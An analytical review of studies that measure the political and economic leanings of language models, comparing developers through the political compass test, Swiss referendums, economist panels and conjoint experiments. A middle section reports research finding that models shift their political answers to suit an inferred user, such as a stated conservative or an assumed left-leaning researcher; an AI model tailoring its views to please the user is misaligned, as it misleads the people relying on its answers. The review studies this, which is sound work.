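The developers' averages differ by up to three points, but models from the same developer can differ by more. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 scored 0.4 and its Claude 3 Haiku −6.9, a gap of 7.3 points that is close to the widest in the table. For these 26 models, the calculation from the worked example gives a mean square of 5.8 between developers and 6.3 within them. The estimated developer variance is therefore zero, so there is no sign of a house effect in these scores.

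Some of the entries look doubtful. Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have identical economic and social coordinates, which is unlikely for two models that each wrote 62 essays. DeepScaler and OpenThinker, two of the four models listed under DeepSeek, were built by other groups from DeepSeek's models or their outputs. Leaving out these two and Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not change the result. More seriously, the table mixes model generations. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi note that most providers' later models were further left, so part of the variation among each developer's models is change over time.

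In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave the political compass test ten times to each of 26 newer models, released in 2024 and 2025, this time in multiple-choice form. All 26 had negative economic scores. OpenAI's eight models ranged from −2.8 to −5.9, Google's three from −3.9 to −6.5, and Meta's four from −3.2 to −4.2. For these three developers, the intraclass correlation works out at about 0.17, and differences this large between them would arise by chance about 19% of the time (F = 1.90). There may be a small house effect, but three developers are too few to establish one.

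xAI's Grok 4 was the clearest outlier, at −0.4. It was also the most market-leaning of the 26 models on the study's other two questionnaires, 8Values and SapplyValues. It was the only xAI model in the group, so the result may be specific to Grok 4.

### Forced choices, paraphrases and free text

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, doubted that compass scores measure anything stable. They reviewed 12 studies that had given the test to language models, ten of which used forced choice, which requires the model to pick one of the listed answers. They then experimented with different ways of asking for an answer, keeping the same 62 statements.

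The first test listed the four options without requiring the model to pick one. OpenAI's four models gave only one valid answer between them, and the most compliant model, from the French company Mistral, gave a valid answer only 76% of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid responses, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides. The political compass test cannot score such responses, although many people would consider them sensible answers to a question about protectionism.

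The researchers then tried four ways of forcing an answer. The mildest asked for only the label of an option, and the most extreme said that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model didn't choose. GPT-4 still hardly ever picked an option, while GPT-3.5 usually did. Meta's Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but not with prompts that mentioned terrible consequences. Researchers therefore have to decide how to handle missing answers. Rozado gave each model up to ten attempts at a question and chose an answer at random if they all failed, which pulls the scores of uncooperative models towards zero.

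The third experiment used ten nearly identical wordings of the question, such as "What is your view" and "What is your perspective". It covered only Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, which had given the most valid answers under forced choice. Mistral's economic score was −3.6 with one wording and −6.0 with another. GPT-3.5's score ranged from −1.5 to −3.2, and the model agreed with 23 of the 62 statements under some wordings but disagreed with them under others.

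Finally, Röttger and colleagues asked the same two models to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post or newspaper commentary. GPT-4 then classified each text as agreeing or disagreeing with the statement. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model changed in the opposite direction on any statement. Of the changes that affected the economic score, 67% for GPT-3.5 and 70% for Mistral moved it towards the market side.

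The experiment shows that a multiple-choice score is a poor guide to what a model will write when asked for an opinion piece. But it doesn't establish that free text reveals a hidden preference for markets. Every reversal was from agreement to disagreement, so these two models may just be readier to disagree when they write at length. A model that had agreed with many left-wing statements would then move to the right even if its economic views hadn't changed.

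Newer models seem much less sensitive to small changes in wording. Sakhawat and colleagues tried the same ten wordings on seven models, several of them from late 2025 or later. Differences between models accounted for 96.9% of the variation in economic scores, and wording accounted for 0.5%. They also gave every model the same strict instructions about the format of its answer, which may have reduced the effect of wording. As in Boustanifar and Mansouri's study, each model came from a different developer, so the 96.9% is not evidence of a house effect.

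### Statements from a tested survey

Another criticism concerns the compass's statements. There is no published record of how they were developed or tested, and some are irrelevant, such as one on whether astrology is accurate. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared the compass with questions on political leaning from the World Values Survey, an international survey that social scientists have used for decades. They put 89 statements from the two sources to 11 models. They tested an original, a reworded and a reversed version of each statement, paired each version with ten different introductions, and ran every combination three times.

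Their score depends on how often a model agrees and disagrees with left-wing and right-wing statements:

lean = [(share agreeing − share disagreeing, right-wing statements) − (share agreeing − share disagreeing, left-wing statements)] / 2

The lean score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 20% of the right-wing statements and disagrees with 70%, and agrees with 60% of the left-wing ones and disagrees with 30%. Its lean is (−0.5 − 0.3) / 2, or −0.4. A model that agreed with everything would score (1 − 1) / 2, or zero. The reversed statements also keep a tendency to agree from counting as a political lean, since a model that agrees with both a statement and its opposite has not taken a side.

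The compass does not fully cancel out this habit of agreeing. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) classified agreement as right-wing on 36 compass statements and left-wing on 20, so a model that agreed with everything would come out somewhat to the right. The imbalance is almost entirely in the social statements. Of the statements they classified as economic, 11 are right-wing and 10 are left-wing, so a habit of agreeing should make little difference to the economic results.

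Faulborn and colleagues found that no model clearly leaned right on either set of statements, but the compass exaggerated GPT-3.5's left-wing lean. GPT-4 was close to the centre, so two OpenAI models again gave quite different results. The two questionnaires ranked the 11 models similarly on economics. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was 0.71, meaning they put about 85% of pairs of models in the same order.

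GPT-3.5's answers on welfare show how much a result can depend on which statements a questionnaire includes. The model agreed with the political compass statement that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, which is scored as right-wing. It also agreed with the World Values Survey statement that the government should do more to see that everyone is provided for, which is scored as left-wing. Faulborn and colleagues treat these as opposite responses, but many people would accept both because they favour generous support for anyone willing to work. A questionnaire with only one of the statements would have recorded only half of that position.

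### Agreement between questionnaires

Defenders of the questionnaires can point out that many studies, using different tests and models, have found a left-wing lean. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) accepts that many of these studies have poor methods but argues that their sheer number shows the bias is real. Törnberg and Schimmel's results support this, since all six models they tested leaned left on the compass, on a political quiz from the Pew Research Center, and on 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of the US public.

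The argument is fairly convincing for a lean that the models share. But for house effects, it matters whether different questionnaires also agree about *which* models lean further. Sakhawat and colleagues report that they do on economics, with correlations of 0.92 between the compass and 8Values and 0.91 between the compass and SapplyValues.

Those correlations probably overstate the agreement. Their p-values imply about 70 data points, which matches seven models tested with ten wordings each. Across the main group of 26 models, the average scores in the study's tables correlate at only 0.71 and 0.53. Without Grok 4, those correlations fall to 0.60 and 0.37. So Grok 4 is unusual on all three questionnaires, but the order of the other models is much less consistent. All three use the same kind of agree-or-disagree statement, and the researchers presented them with nearly the same prompt, so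 part of the remaining agreement could come from the method.

### Does a shared flaw cancel out?

A different defence accepts that questionnaires have flaws but holds that these cancel out when developers are compared. As with prompt wording, that is true only if a flaw affects both developers' models alike:

measured gap between A and B = gap without the flaw + (flaw's effect on A − flaw's effect on B)

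The experiments on wording show that the last term can be large. When Röttger and colleagues asked how a model would "perceive" each statement, Mistral 7B got its most left-wing economic score, −6.0, and GPT-3.5 got its least left-wing, −1.5. A researcher who happened to choose that verb would have found a gap of 4.5 points between the two models. But Mistral's score with "perspective" and GPT-3.5's with "state your opinion" differ by only 0.4 points.

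Changing the format can have an even larger effect. Three models appear in both Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's essay study and Sakhawat and colleagues' multiple-choice study.

| Model | Developer | Multiple-choice economic score | Essay economic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | −2.8 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | OpenAI | −5.9 | −6.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | −3.2 | −6.4 |

GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout score nearly the same on the multiple-choice test but six points apart in the essays, because one moved towards the market side and the other towards intervention. The format may not be the only cause of these opposite shifts, since the studies differed in other ways, including the randomness settings and the use of GPT-3.5 as a grader.

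Models also differ in how much their answers change when the user states a political identity. Törnberg and Schimmel added a sentence in which the user identified as a conservative Republican and asked for the model's view. On their scale, which runs from −2 (left) to +2 (right) and covers the whole compass, DeepSeek-R1 moved from −1.26 to +0.73, while GPT-4o moved only from −1.12 to −0.50. DeepSeek's model went from slightly left of OpenAI's to well right of it.

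This sentence might act more as an instruction to answer like a Republican than as a description of the user. Törnberg and Schimmel think instruction-following can explain only part of the effect. When they asked models which answer the user wanted to hear, without describing the user, the models chose the Democratic-leaning answer 75% of the time. They conclude that models adjust their answers to suit an assumed user, typically a researcher, who favours left-wing answers. The comparison between developers doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because the same sentence moved the models by very different amounts.

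Milder descriptions of the user can matter too. On the 30 most partisan Pew questions, GPT-5 gave the answers closest to Democrats' of the six models when the prompt did not describe the user, but the second furthest when the prompt described the user as "an ordinary American answering a survey". The exact order is uncertain because the test was small, with only two runs per question.

None of these experiments shows that the reactions depend on the developer. GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to +0.47 when the user was a conservative Republican, a much bigger change than GPT-4o's, although OpenAI made both. A model's size can also matter. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues told seven models to adopt left-libertarian personas. The models with at least 70 billion parameters moved left on economics, as intended, but three of the four smallest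 moved right. Generations of one family can differ too. *Large Means Left* (2025) used a German voting questionnaire and found that translating the statements into English had opposite effects on Llama 2 and Llama 3, both from Meta.

A flaw can therefore create an apparent house effect if one developer's models in a study are smaller or older than another's. For minor changes in wording, the defence holds up reasonably well with newer models. In Sakhawat and colleagues' study, the model and the wording together accounted for all but 2.6% of the variation in economic scores, and that remainder includes any tendency of the wordings to affect some models more than others. A comparison of developers would need to hold up under the larger changes, to the answer format and the described user.

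### Swiss questionnaires and referendums

Questions about real policies avoid some of the compass's vagueness. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, used two sources from Switzerland. The first was Smartvote, a website that matches voters with candidates by asking both about specific proposals, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler compared 66 models with 184 members of the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, who had completed the same questionnaire before the 2023 election.

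The models as a group were to the left of the average member. They agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. More than half of the models departed from this order somewhere, most often by agreeing most with the centrist Green Liberals.

The models leaned left in nine of the 13 policy categories. The exceptions were democracy and media, security, foreign policy, and ethics. None of these is mainly economic, so the models evidently leaned left in the economic categories too. However, Barmettler does not publish separate figures for the economic categories. He also excluded eight questions about how to divide the federal budget because their format did not suit the analysis, though he acknowledges that the left and right are often most divided on fiscal questions like these.

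The models differed little from one another. On the main left–right dimension, the average model was 3.6 times as far from the average member of parliament as the standard deviation between models. Leading models from 19 families agreed with one another more closely (92.3%) than politicians from the same party did (88.6%). Neither the developer's country nor whether the model was open or closed predicted its position, and in 12 comparisons of older and newer models, six moved in each direction. Barmettler did not test the effect of the developer, but any house effects on this overall scale must be small compared with the lean the models share. House effects could still be larger on particular economic questions, since differences in opposite directions would cancel out in an overall score.

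The second source was 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026, on subjects including taxation, healthcare, energy and agriculture. Barmettler gave nine models, one from each developer, the official summary of each referendum and asked them to vote yes or no. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in the main test, so Barmettler compared the other eight models' votes with the parties' official recommendations.

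On Smartvote, the eight models agreed with the Social Democrats more than with The Centre, a centrist party, by 4 percentage points. On the referendums, they agreed with The Centre more, by 22 points. The average correlation between how far right a party was and how much a model agreed with it rose from −0.77 to +0.34. All eight models changed in the same direction (p = 0.008, the smallest value the test can give with eight models). A model's position on Smartvote did not predict how it would vote on the referendums (ρ = −0.25, p = 0.55).

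Barmettler's preferred explanation is that models support progressive principles but become cautious when they face a concrete bill. Left-wing parties more often recommend change, so a model that rejects more proposals will agree with them less. This is plausible, but the contrast between principle and practice is not entirely clear. A minimum wage of 4,000 francs is already quite concrete, and the Smartvote prompts gave arguments for and against each proposal, while the referendum summaries in the main test did not. The two tests also covered different issues and used different answer scales. The change to yes-or-no answers could explain part of the fall in agreement, though Barmettler argues it could not reverse the correlation.

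The models may also have memorized some of the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority in 47 of the 48 referendums. Barmettler notes that memorizing the outcome would not by itself determine which party a model agreed with. But a model that had memorized results would look centrist if centrist parties usually back the winning side. Models with known release dates did not agree with the public significantly less on referendums held after their release, but this comparison used very few votes. Llama 4 Maverick and Cohere's Command A, for example, had only eight each.

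The eight models differed much more on the referendums than on Smartvote. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on eight, while the other six models did not differ significantly from an even split. Grok and Mistral rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. On economic policy, a tendency to vote no has no fixed direction, because a vote against a new benefit is market-leaning and a vote against a tax cut is usually intervention-leaning. Mistral Large's tendency also depended on the language. It voted yes 17% of the time in German but 82% of the time in Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, when it answered at all.

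## Comparing models with panels of economists

Since 2011, the Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business has regularly asked a panel of leading economists whether they agree with statements about economic policy. Researchers can put the same statements to AI models and compare the answers. This helps show whether a model's answer about a tariff, for example, is one that someone familiar with the research would give. A political quiz can't show that, though it can show whether a model is to the left or right of some group of people.

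### How the panels work

The US panel was formerly called the IGM Economic Experts Panel. Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, explain that it started with 41 senior academics from seven leading departments: Berkeley, Chicago, Harvard, MIT, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. The organisers chose people who differed in age, region, specialism and political party. Chicago Booth's Clark Center now runs three panels, covering the US, Europe and finance, and describes the members as senior faculty at elite research universities (*Clark Center Panels*).

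Members choose an answer from strongly agree to strongly disagree, or give no opinion, and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The centre publishes each member's vote by name, often with a comment. *Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) reports that the organisers usually send members a draft first so that they can object to unclear wording.

These statements are much closer to real policy debates than those in the political compass test. For example, the Clark Center has asked its *US Economic Experts Panel* whether a border adjustment tax would substantially raise consumer prices, and whether a tax plan of President Trump's would pay for itself through growth. Some polls also separate predictions from value judgements. In a poll on a $9 minimum wage, the Clark Center asked whether the increase would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and then whether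 the costs were small enough, compared with the benefits, to make the policy desirable. If two models differed only on the second question, they would probably be weighing costs and benefits differently.

Even carefully worded questions can be ambiguous. When the Clark Center asked whether a $15 minimum wage would leave employment among low-wage workers "substantially lower", Richard Schmalensee of MIT commented: "Lower, probably; substantially lower, not clear at all." William Nordhaus of Yale expected a fall of perhaps 1–2%. Two economists, or two models, could therefore make the same forecast and answer differently because only one treats a 2% fall as substantial.

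The choice of benchmark matters on topics such as tariffs, which politicians argue about far more than economists do. The Clark Center's *Tariffs and the Economy* (2025) describes a 2018 poll in which 94% of the panel, weighted by confidence, agreed that global supply chains had probably made tariffs substantially more costly than they would have been 25 years earlier. A model that gives the same answer may look market-leaning on a political questionnaire, even though its answer matches the view of nearly all of these economists.

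### Economists have leanings too

Gordon and Dahl looked for opposing camps in the US panel's answers to its first 80 questions and found none. Only 6% of answers contradicted the majority view, and members of the same department were no more likely to agree with each other than with other panelists. Panelists disagreed least often on subjects with a large academic literature, which suggests that their answers reflect research as well as opinion.

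Van Gunten and colleagues reanalysed the panel after it had answered nearly 200 questions, and they found an ideological pattern. They used principal components analysis, a method for finding dimensions along which answers to many questions vary together. The main dimension ran from intervention-leaning to market-leaning. Economists who favoured a higher minimum wage also tended to support the 2009 stimulus and the rescue of US carmakers, and to be sceptical of school vouchers. This dimension explained only 10–12% of the variation, but none of 1,000 random reshuffles of the data produced one as strong.

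The two results are compatible. Gordon and Dahl looked for separate clusters, and a spectrum with many people in the middle doesn't produce any. Van Gunten (2023), in *Mapping economists' belief spaces using survey data*, later found a similar alignment in a representative survey, so it is not unique to this panel. The panel's average therefore depends on whom the organisers invited and, like the average of five pollsters, is not a neutral zero.

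Many of the questions are also easy. On 30% of the items that Van Gunten and colleagues examined, no economist took the side opposite the majority. Some of these items concerned textbook points, such as the disadvantages of the gold standard. A model can agree with the panel on all of these items and still have unusual views on rent control.

### Fifteen models and 885 propositions

Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, compared 15 models with all three panels. They collected 45,983 answers from 179 economists to 885 propositions, published between November 2011 and January 2026. They tested one older and two more recent models from each of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They prompted each model to answer as an expert academic economist, pick one of five options from strongly agree to strongly disagree, give its reasoning in one or two sentences, and rate its confidence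 from 1 to 10. They set the temperature to zero, the least random setting.

With three models from each developer, the study can separate the effect of the developer from that of the individual model. But it used only one prompt, so it cannot measure the effect of wording.

The main measure is the match rate, the share of propositions on which a model chose the economists' most common answer. The table gives the answers of one recent model from each developer and the match rates of all 15 models, as percentages. The economists' shares are rescaled to leave out the 17.9% of responses with no opinion, an option the models did not have.

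| Model | Strongly agree | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Match rate | Match rates of the developer's other two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 0.0 | 64.2 | 19.9 | 15.5 | 0.5 | 63.6 | 61.4, 58.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 1.4 | 59.8 | 12.2 | 20.3 | 6.3 | 61.2 | 64.6, 58.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.0 | 49.5 | 32.9 | 15.9 | 1.7 | 58.9 | 57.6, 56.8 |
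| DeepSeek Reasoner (DeepSeek) | 0.0 | 52.9 | 8.1 | 34.9 | 4.1 | 51.6 | 56.0, 54.8 |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 0.0 | 48.6 | 0.7 | 43.7 | 7.0 | 45.2 | 59.3, 59.0 |
| Average of all 15 models | 0.1 | 59.9 | 12.5 | 24.8 | 2.7 | 57.8 | |
| Economists | 16.0 | 40.6 | 25.6 | 14.1 | 3.8 | 52.4 | |

The models almost never chose "strongly agree". Combining "agree" and "strongly agree" removes most of the difference in agreement, since the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 57% for economists who expressed a view. The models disagreed more often, at 27.5% compared with 17.9% for the economists.

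The answer shares describe individual models rather than developers as a whole. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "uncertain" to about a third of the propositions, while the company's older Claude 3 Haiku hardly ever did, even when the economists were deeply divided.

### Agreement within and between developers

Models from the same developer agreed with each other only slightly more than with competitors' models, which is evidence against strong house effects. On average, two models from the same developer gave the same answer to 70.8% of the propositions, compared with 69.2% for two models from different developers. The gap of 1.6 percentage points is about 14 of the 885 propositions. Pairs of economists agreed on only 39.1%.

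This is good evidence against a large house effect on these questions, but not precise enough to rule out a small one. Three models from each of five developers form only 15 pairs within developers, compared with 90 between them. The pairs also overlap, because each model belongs to 14 of them. Gürdal and Torul give no margin of error for the gap.

The mix of old and new models may also hide some similarity within developers. The study divides models into two generations, older and recent. Only five of the 15 same-developer pairs are from the same generation, compared with 50 of the 90 pairs from different developers. If models from the same generation tend to resemble each other, this imbalance raises agreement between developers relative to agreement within them. A fairer test would compare pairs with similar gaps between their release dates.

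A bigger limitation is that agreement rates don't measure the direction of disagreement. Suppose two developers' models agree on 70% of propositions and are one step apart on the other 30%. The average gap is zero if the differences go equally in both directions, but 0.3 points on the five-point scale if one developer's models always favor more intervention when they differ. Only the second case is a house effect in overall lean, though the agreement rate is 70% in both.

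To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to decide which answer to each proposition leans toward intervention, because disagreement, like a no vote in the Swiss referendums, can favor intervention on one proposition and oppose it on another. Gordon and Dahl did this for some of the early propositions by marking which answer fitted "Chicago price theory" and which reflected concern about inequality or market failure. Coding the propositions this way would make the 15 models' answers much more useful for measuring house effects.

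Applying the calculation from the worked example to the match rates gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.25, and differences between developers this large would arise by chance about 17% of the time (F = 2.00). Grok 4.1 accounts for nearly half of the variation within developers. Without it the p-value falls to about 0.02, but leaving out a model after seeing its result is a poor way to test for a difference. All three DeepSeek models matched the economists less often than every model from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, a pattern worth checking with new models. Match rates measure only closeness to the panel, so the DeepSeek models' disagreements with it could lean left, right or both ways.

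Models agree with each other more often than economists do, partly because models put most of their answers into one category. Two respondents answering independently would agree about 44% of the time if they had the models' average answer shares, and 28% if they had the economists'. Even so, actual agreement is further above the rate expected from independent answers for models than for economists.

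Models also agreed with each other more often than economists did on contested questions. Among the third of propositions on which the economists' votes were most spread out, pairs of models agreed 61.0% of the time and pairs of economists 31.2%. On the most settled third, the figures were 79.6% and 46.5%. Gürdal and Torul do not split the 61.0% figure into pairs from the same developer and pairs from different developers, which is the comparison that matters most for house effects.

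Shared training text may explain why the models agree, and it may well include the published polls. If the models were only recalling poll results, agreement should fall sharply on newer propositions. It fell from 72% for propositions published in 2011–2018 to 66% for those from 2024–2026, so recall seems unlikely to be the main explanation. Whatever the cause, asking several developers' models does not provide several independent opinions. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) similarly concludes that polling many models cannot replace polling real people.

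Gürdal and Torul also tested recall directly by comparing propositions published just before and just after the end of a model's training data. The average error of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was 0.21 points higher for propositions published after that date (p = 0.028), while Claude 3 Haiku's did not change significantly. They describe this as a difference between model families, but they tested only one older model from each developer, and by a rough calculation the two changes do not differ significantly (p ≈ 0.09).

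### From Grok 4 to Grok 4.1

The largest change in the study was between two models from the same developer. Grok 4 matched the economists on 59.0% of the propositions, while Grok 4.1 matched them on 45.2%. This 13.8-point drop is nearly twice the gap between the developers with the highest and lowest average match rates, Google (61.3%) and DeepSeek (54.2%).

Grok 3 and Grok 4 both matched the panel slightly more often than any of Anthropic's models did, so someone who tested only Grok 4.1 might wrongly conclude that xAI's models have unusual views on economics. Grok 4 matched the panel at an ordinary rate, even though it was the clearest outlier in Sakhawat and colleagues' political questionnaires.

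Grok 4.1 almost stopped answering "uncertain", but this cannot fully explain the change. The study also reports how often a model's answer was within one step of the economists' most common answer, and that figure fell from 91.9% to 78.0%. When the most common answer is "uncertain", both "agree" and "disagree" are within one step, so a model that merely stopped answering "uncertain" would still score well. Grok 4.1 must have taken the opposite side from the most common answer on at least 14% of propositions.

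The correlation between the model's answers and the economists' average fell only slightly, from 0.68 for Grok 4 to 0.66 for Grok 4.1. So Grok 4.1 was still more likely to agree with propositions that economists supported than with those they didn't, but it seems to have become much more likely to disagree overall. Its average confidence rating also rose, from 7.7 to 8.4 out of 10.

Gürdal and Torul think the cause was probably a change in how xAI trained this release to behave. That is plausible, but the answers alone are not enough to establish it. With only one prompt, it is also possible that Grok 4.1 reacts unusually to being told it is an expert economist.

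### The most common answer may be wrong

A match rate treats the economists' most common answer as correct. This is reasonable when nearly all of them agree, but much less so when they are divided. Gordon and Dahl describe a poll on whether the Federal Reserve's new policies in 2011 would raise economic growth by at least one percentage point in 2012. The most common answer was "uncertain", at 41%, but 37% of the panel disagreed and another 17% strongly disagreed, for a total of 54%. A model that answered "disagree" would therefore have counted as a mismatch, even though most of the panel disagreed to some degree.

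On another question, whether fracking would substantially increase US exports of goods, the panel split almost equally between agreeing, disagreeing and being uncertain. A few different votes could have changed which answer counted as correct.

On average, the economists gave the panel's most common answer 52.4% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models gave it more often. This doesn't make the models better economists, because a model that reliably repeats the profession's typical view will score higher than individuals who each depart from it on different questions, even if some of those departures are right. The match rate also gives specialists no extra weight, although Gordon and Dahl found that they were more confident in their own fields.

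The match rate also makes models look worse on contested questions, partly because any single answer will be far from many of the economists' answers when they are split. Gürdal and Torul found that models' errors grew as the economists' votes became more spread out, and they conclude that models fail on contested questions, but the spread itself explains part of that growth. It would be fairer to compare how often a model agrees with a randomly chosen economist to how often two economists agree with each other.

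When a proposition is about what should happen, a mismatch between a model and the panel may reflect different priorities rather than a factual mistake. A keyword search put 134 of the propositions in this category, and every model matched the panel less often on these than on the rest. The difference ranged from 2.7 points for Claude 3 Haiku to 15.6 for Grok 3.

Economists can also be wrong about facts, and the only way to find out is to compare their answers with evidence. In one task from *EconCausal* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, three economists answered 23.3% of the questions correctly, while models whose developers keep the weights private answered 50.3% correctly.

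### Two conflicting findings on ideology

Gürdal and Torul measured the models' ideology in two ways and got opposite results. For the first, they calculated how much more often a model's votes matched those of economists at particular institutions than those of other economists answering the same proposition. Chicago and the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, represented the market-leaning tradition, and Harvard, MIT and Berkeley the intervention-leaning one. The table shows the results in percentage points.

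| Model | Extra matches with Chicago and Hoover | Extra matches with Harvard, MIT and Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.78 | 1.85 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 2.24 | 1.04 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.77 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.61 | 1.33 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.80 | 1.89 |

The Chicago and Hoover figure was statistically significant for 13 of the 15 models, which Gürdal and Torul interpret as a market-leaning bias. But that test compares Chicago and Hoover with economists at other institutions, such as Yale and Princeton. If the models leaned toward markets, the first column should be higher than the second. It was higher for 10 of the 15 models, but 15 fair coin flips would give at least 10 heads about 15% of the time. Each figure in the table also has a standard error of 0.5 to 0.7 points, so the smaller gaps could easily be chance.

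An economist's department only partly indicates their ideology, since Van Gunten and colleagues found economists from both groups in the centre. Answering style could matter just as much. Models almost never choose "strongly agree", so they will more often match economists who give moderate answers, whatever those economists' politics. The models were 1.85 percentage points less likely to match an economist for every extra point of confidence the economist reported, an effect about as large as most in the table.

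The second measurement used the models' written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a typical justification for each of the five possible answers to every proposition. An OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then measured how similar each model's reasoning was to the five justifications. A formula converted the similarities into probabilities:

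probability of answer k = exp(similarity to k / 0.01) / sum of exp(similarity to j / 0.01) over all five answers j

The reasoning's position on the five-point scale is the average of the five answers, weighted by these probabilities. Because the formula divides by 0.01, small differences in similarity produce large differences in probability. If a text's similarity is 0.80 to the "agree" justification and 0.78 to the "disagree" one, "agree" gets more than seven times the probability of "disagree".

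Claude also simulated three well-known economists, writing a justification for each one on every proposition. Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Emmanuel Saez of Berkeley represented the intervention-leaning side and John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution the market-leaning side. The same method converted these justifications into answers. Ten of the 15 models were closest to the simulated Acemoglu, four to Saez and only Grok 4.1 to Cochrane. On the 346 propositions where the simulated Acemoglu and Cochrane were at least two points apart, 14 models leaned towards Acemoglu.

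This second finding depends heavily on Claude, which wrote both the simulated economists and the reference statements that determined their positions, and was also one of the models tested. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that the reference statements could favour Anthropic's models. Also, if Claude's simulated Acemoglu sounds like a typical careful AI answer and its Cochrane like a caricature, models from every developer will seem to side with Acemoglu. The average distances are also very similar, at 1.10 to Acemoglu, 1.12 to Saez and 1.16 to Cochrane.

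Some results suggest that the method misreads the models' reasoning. GPT-5.2's votes matched the economists' most common answer 63.6% of the time, but the positions assigned to its reasoning matched only 34.9% of the time. Across the 15 models, the average distance between a model's votes and the positions assigned to its reasoning ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 points. Gürdal and Torul believe that the reasoning reveals convictions that training has taught models to leave out of their votes. Measurement error is at least as likely to explain much of the gap, because arguments for and against the same proposition use many of the same words.

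Real data could test both parts of the method. Panel members often publish a comment with their vote, so researchers could check whether the embedding method recovers an economist's vote from the comment. Acemoglu and Saez both sit on the US panel, so their actual votes could replace Claude's versions. The real Acemoglu may be harder to place than the simulated one, since he commented in the Clark Center's $15 poll that low minimum wages do not significantly harm employment but that the harm probably grows at higher levels. Researchers could also have other developers' models write the simulated economists and the reference statements, to show how much of the result comes from Claude.

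Comparing the models' votes with the panel's real votes gives a different picture from both findings. The votes of eight of the 15 models, including at least one from every developer, correlated most closely with those of Raj Chetty of Harvard. That is hard to reconcile with a strong preference for Chicago economists, and it gives no sign that developers follow different schools of thought.

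## Experiments on economic trade-offs and causal predictions

Researchers can test a model's priorities and its predictions separately. To test priorities, they can give every model the same forecast of a policy's effects and ask whether it supports the policy, so that only the models' priorities can vary. To test predictions, they can ask what effect a policy had in a particular setting, which shouldn't depend on the model's priorities, and check the answer against a published finding.

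### Supporting a policy with a known forecast

Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, took the first approach with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge many descriptions that vary in several features at once and a regression estimates how much each feature affects their judgments. Chupilkin told a model that it was a finance minister whose cabinet was about to vote on a large fiscal stimulus, gave it a two-year forecast, and asked it to rate its support from 0 to 100.

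The forecast covered seven outcomes, each at a higher or lower level. Inflation, for example, would either stay near 2% or reach 5%, and public debt would either stay below 60% of GDP or reach 90%. Seven outcomes with two levels each make 128 possible forecasts. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rated every forecast 100 times for each of five policies, which gave 64,000 answers. Four other models rated only the stimulus. The regression is:

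support = constant + b₁ × growth + b₂ × inequality + b₃ × environmental harm + b₄ × public debt + b₅ × inflation + b₆ × unemployment + b₇ × financial risk + error

Each variable equals 1 if the forecast has the higher level of that outcome and 0 if it has the lower level. If b₆ is −20, higher unemployment reduces support by 20 points when the rest of the forecast stays the same. Because every combination appears equally often, each weight is the average support at the higher level minus the average support at the lower level. Across the five policies, GPT-4o mini's average support was 69 when the forecast had low unemployment and 53 when it had high unemployment.

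This simple sum describes GPT-4o mini's answers well. Its weights imply scores of 99.6 for the best possible forecast and 23.2 for the worst, and the actual averages were 99.3 and 25.9. The table shows the weights for the stimulus.

| Outcome at its higher level | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | −17.5 | −36.1 | −12.1 | −41.7 | −22.6 |
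| Environmental harm | −11.5 | −22.6 | −6.8 | −10.4 | −15.4 |
| Inequality | −12.5 | −16.3 | −9.2 | −9.9 | −17.4 |
| Financial risk | −12.9 | −15.0 | −8.5 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
| Public debt | −9.0 | −17.7 | −6.8 | −5.8 | −12.4 |
| Inflation | −5.9 | −6.9 | −1.7 | −2.4 | −11.9 |
| Growth | +2.2 | +6.3 | +0.3 | +2.6 | −0.9 |

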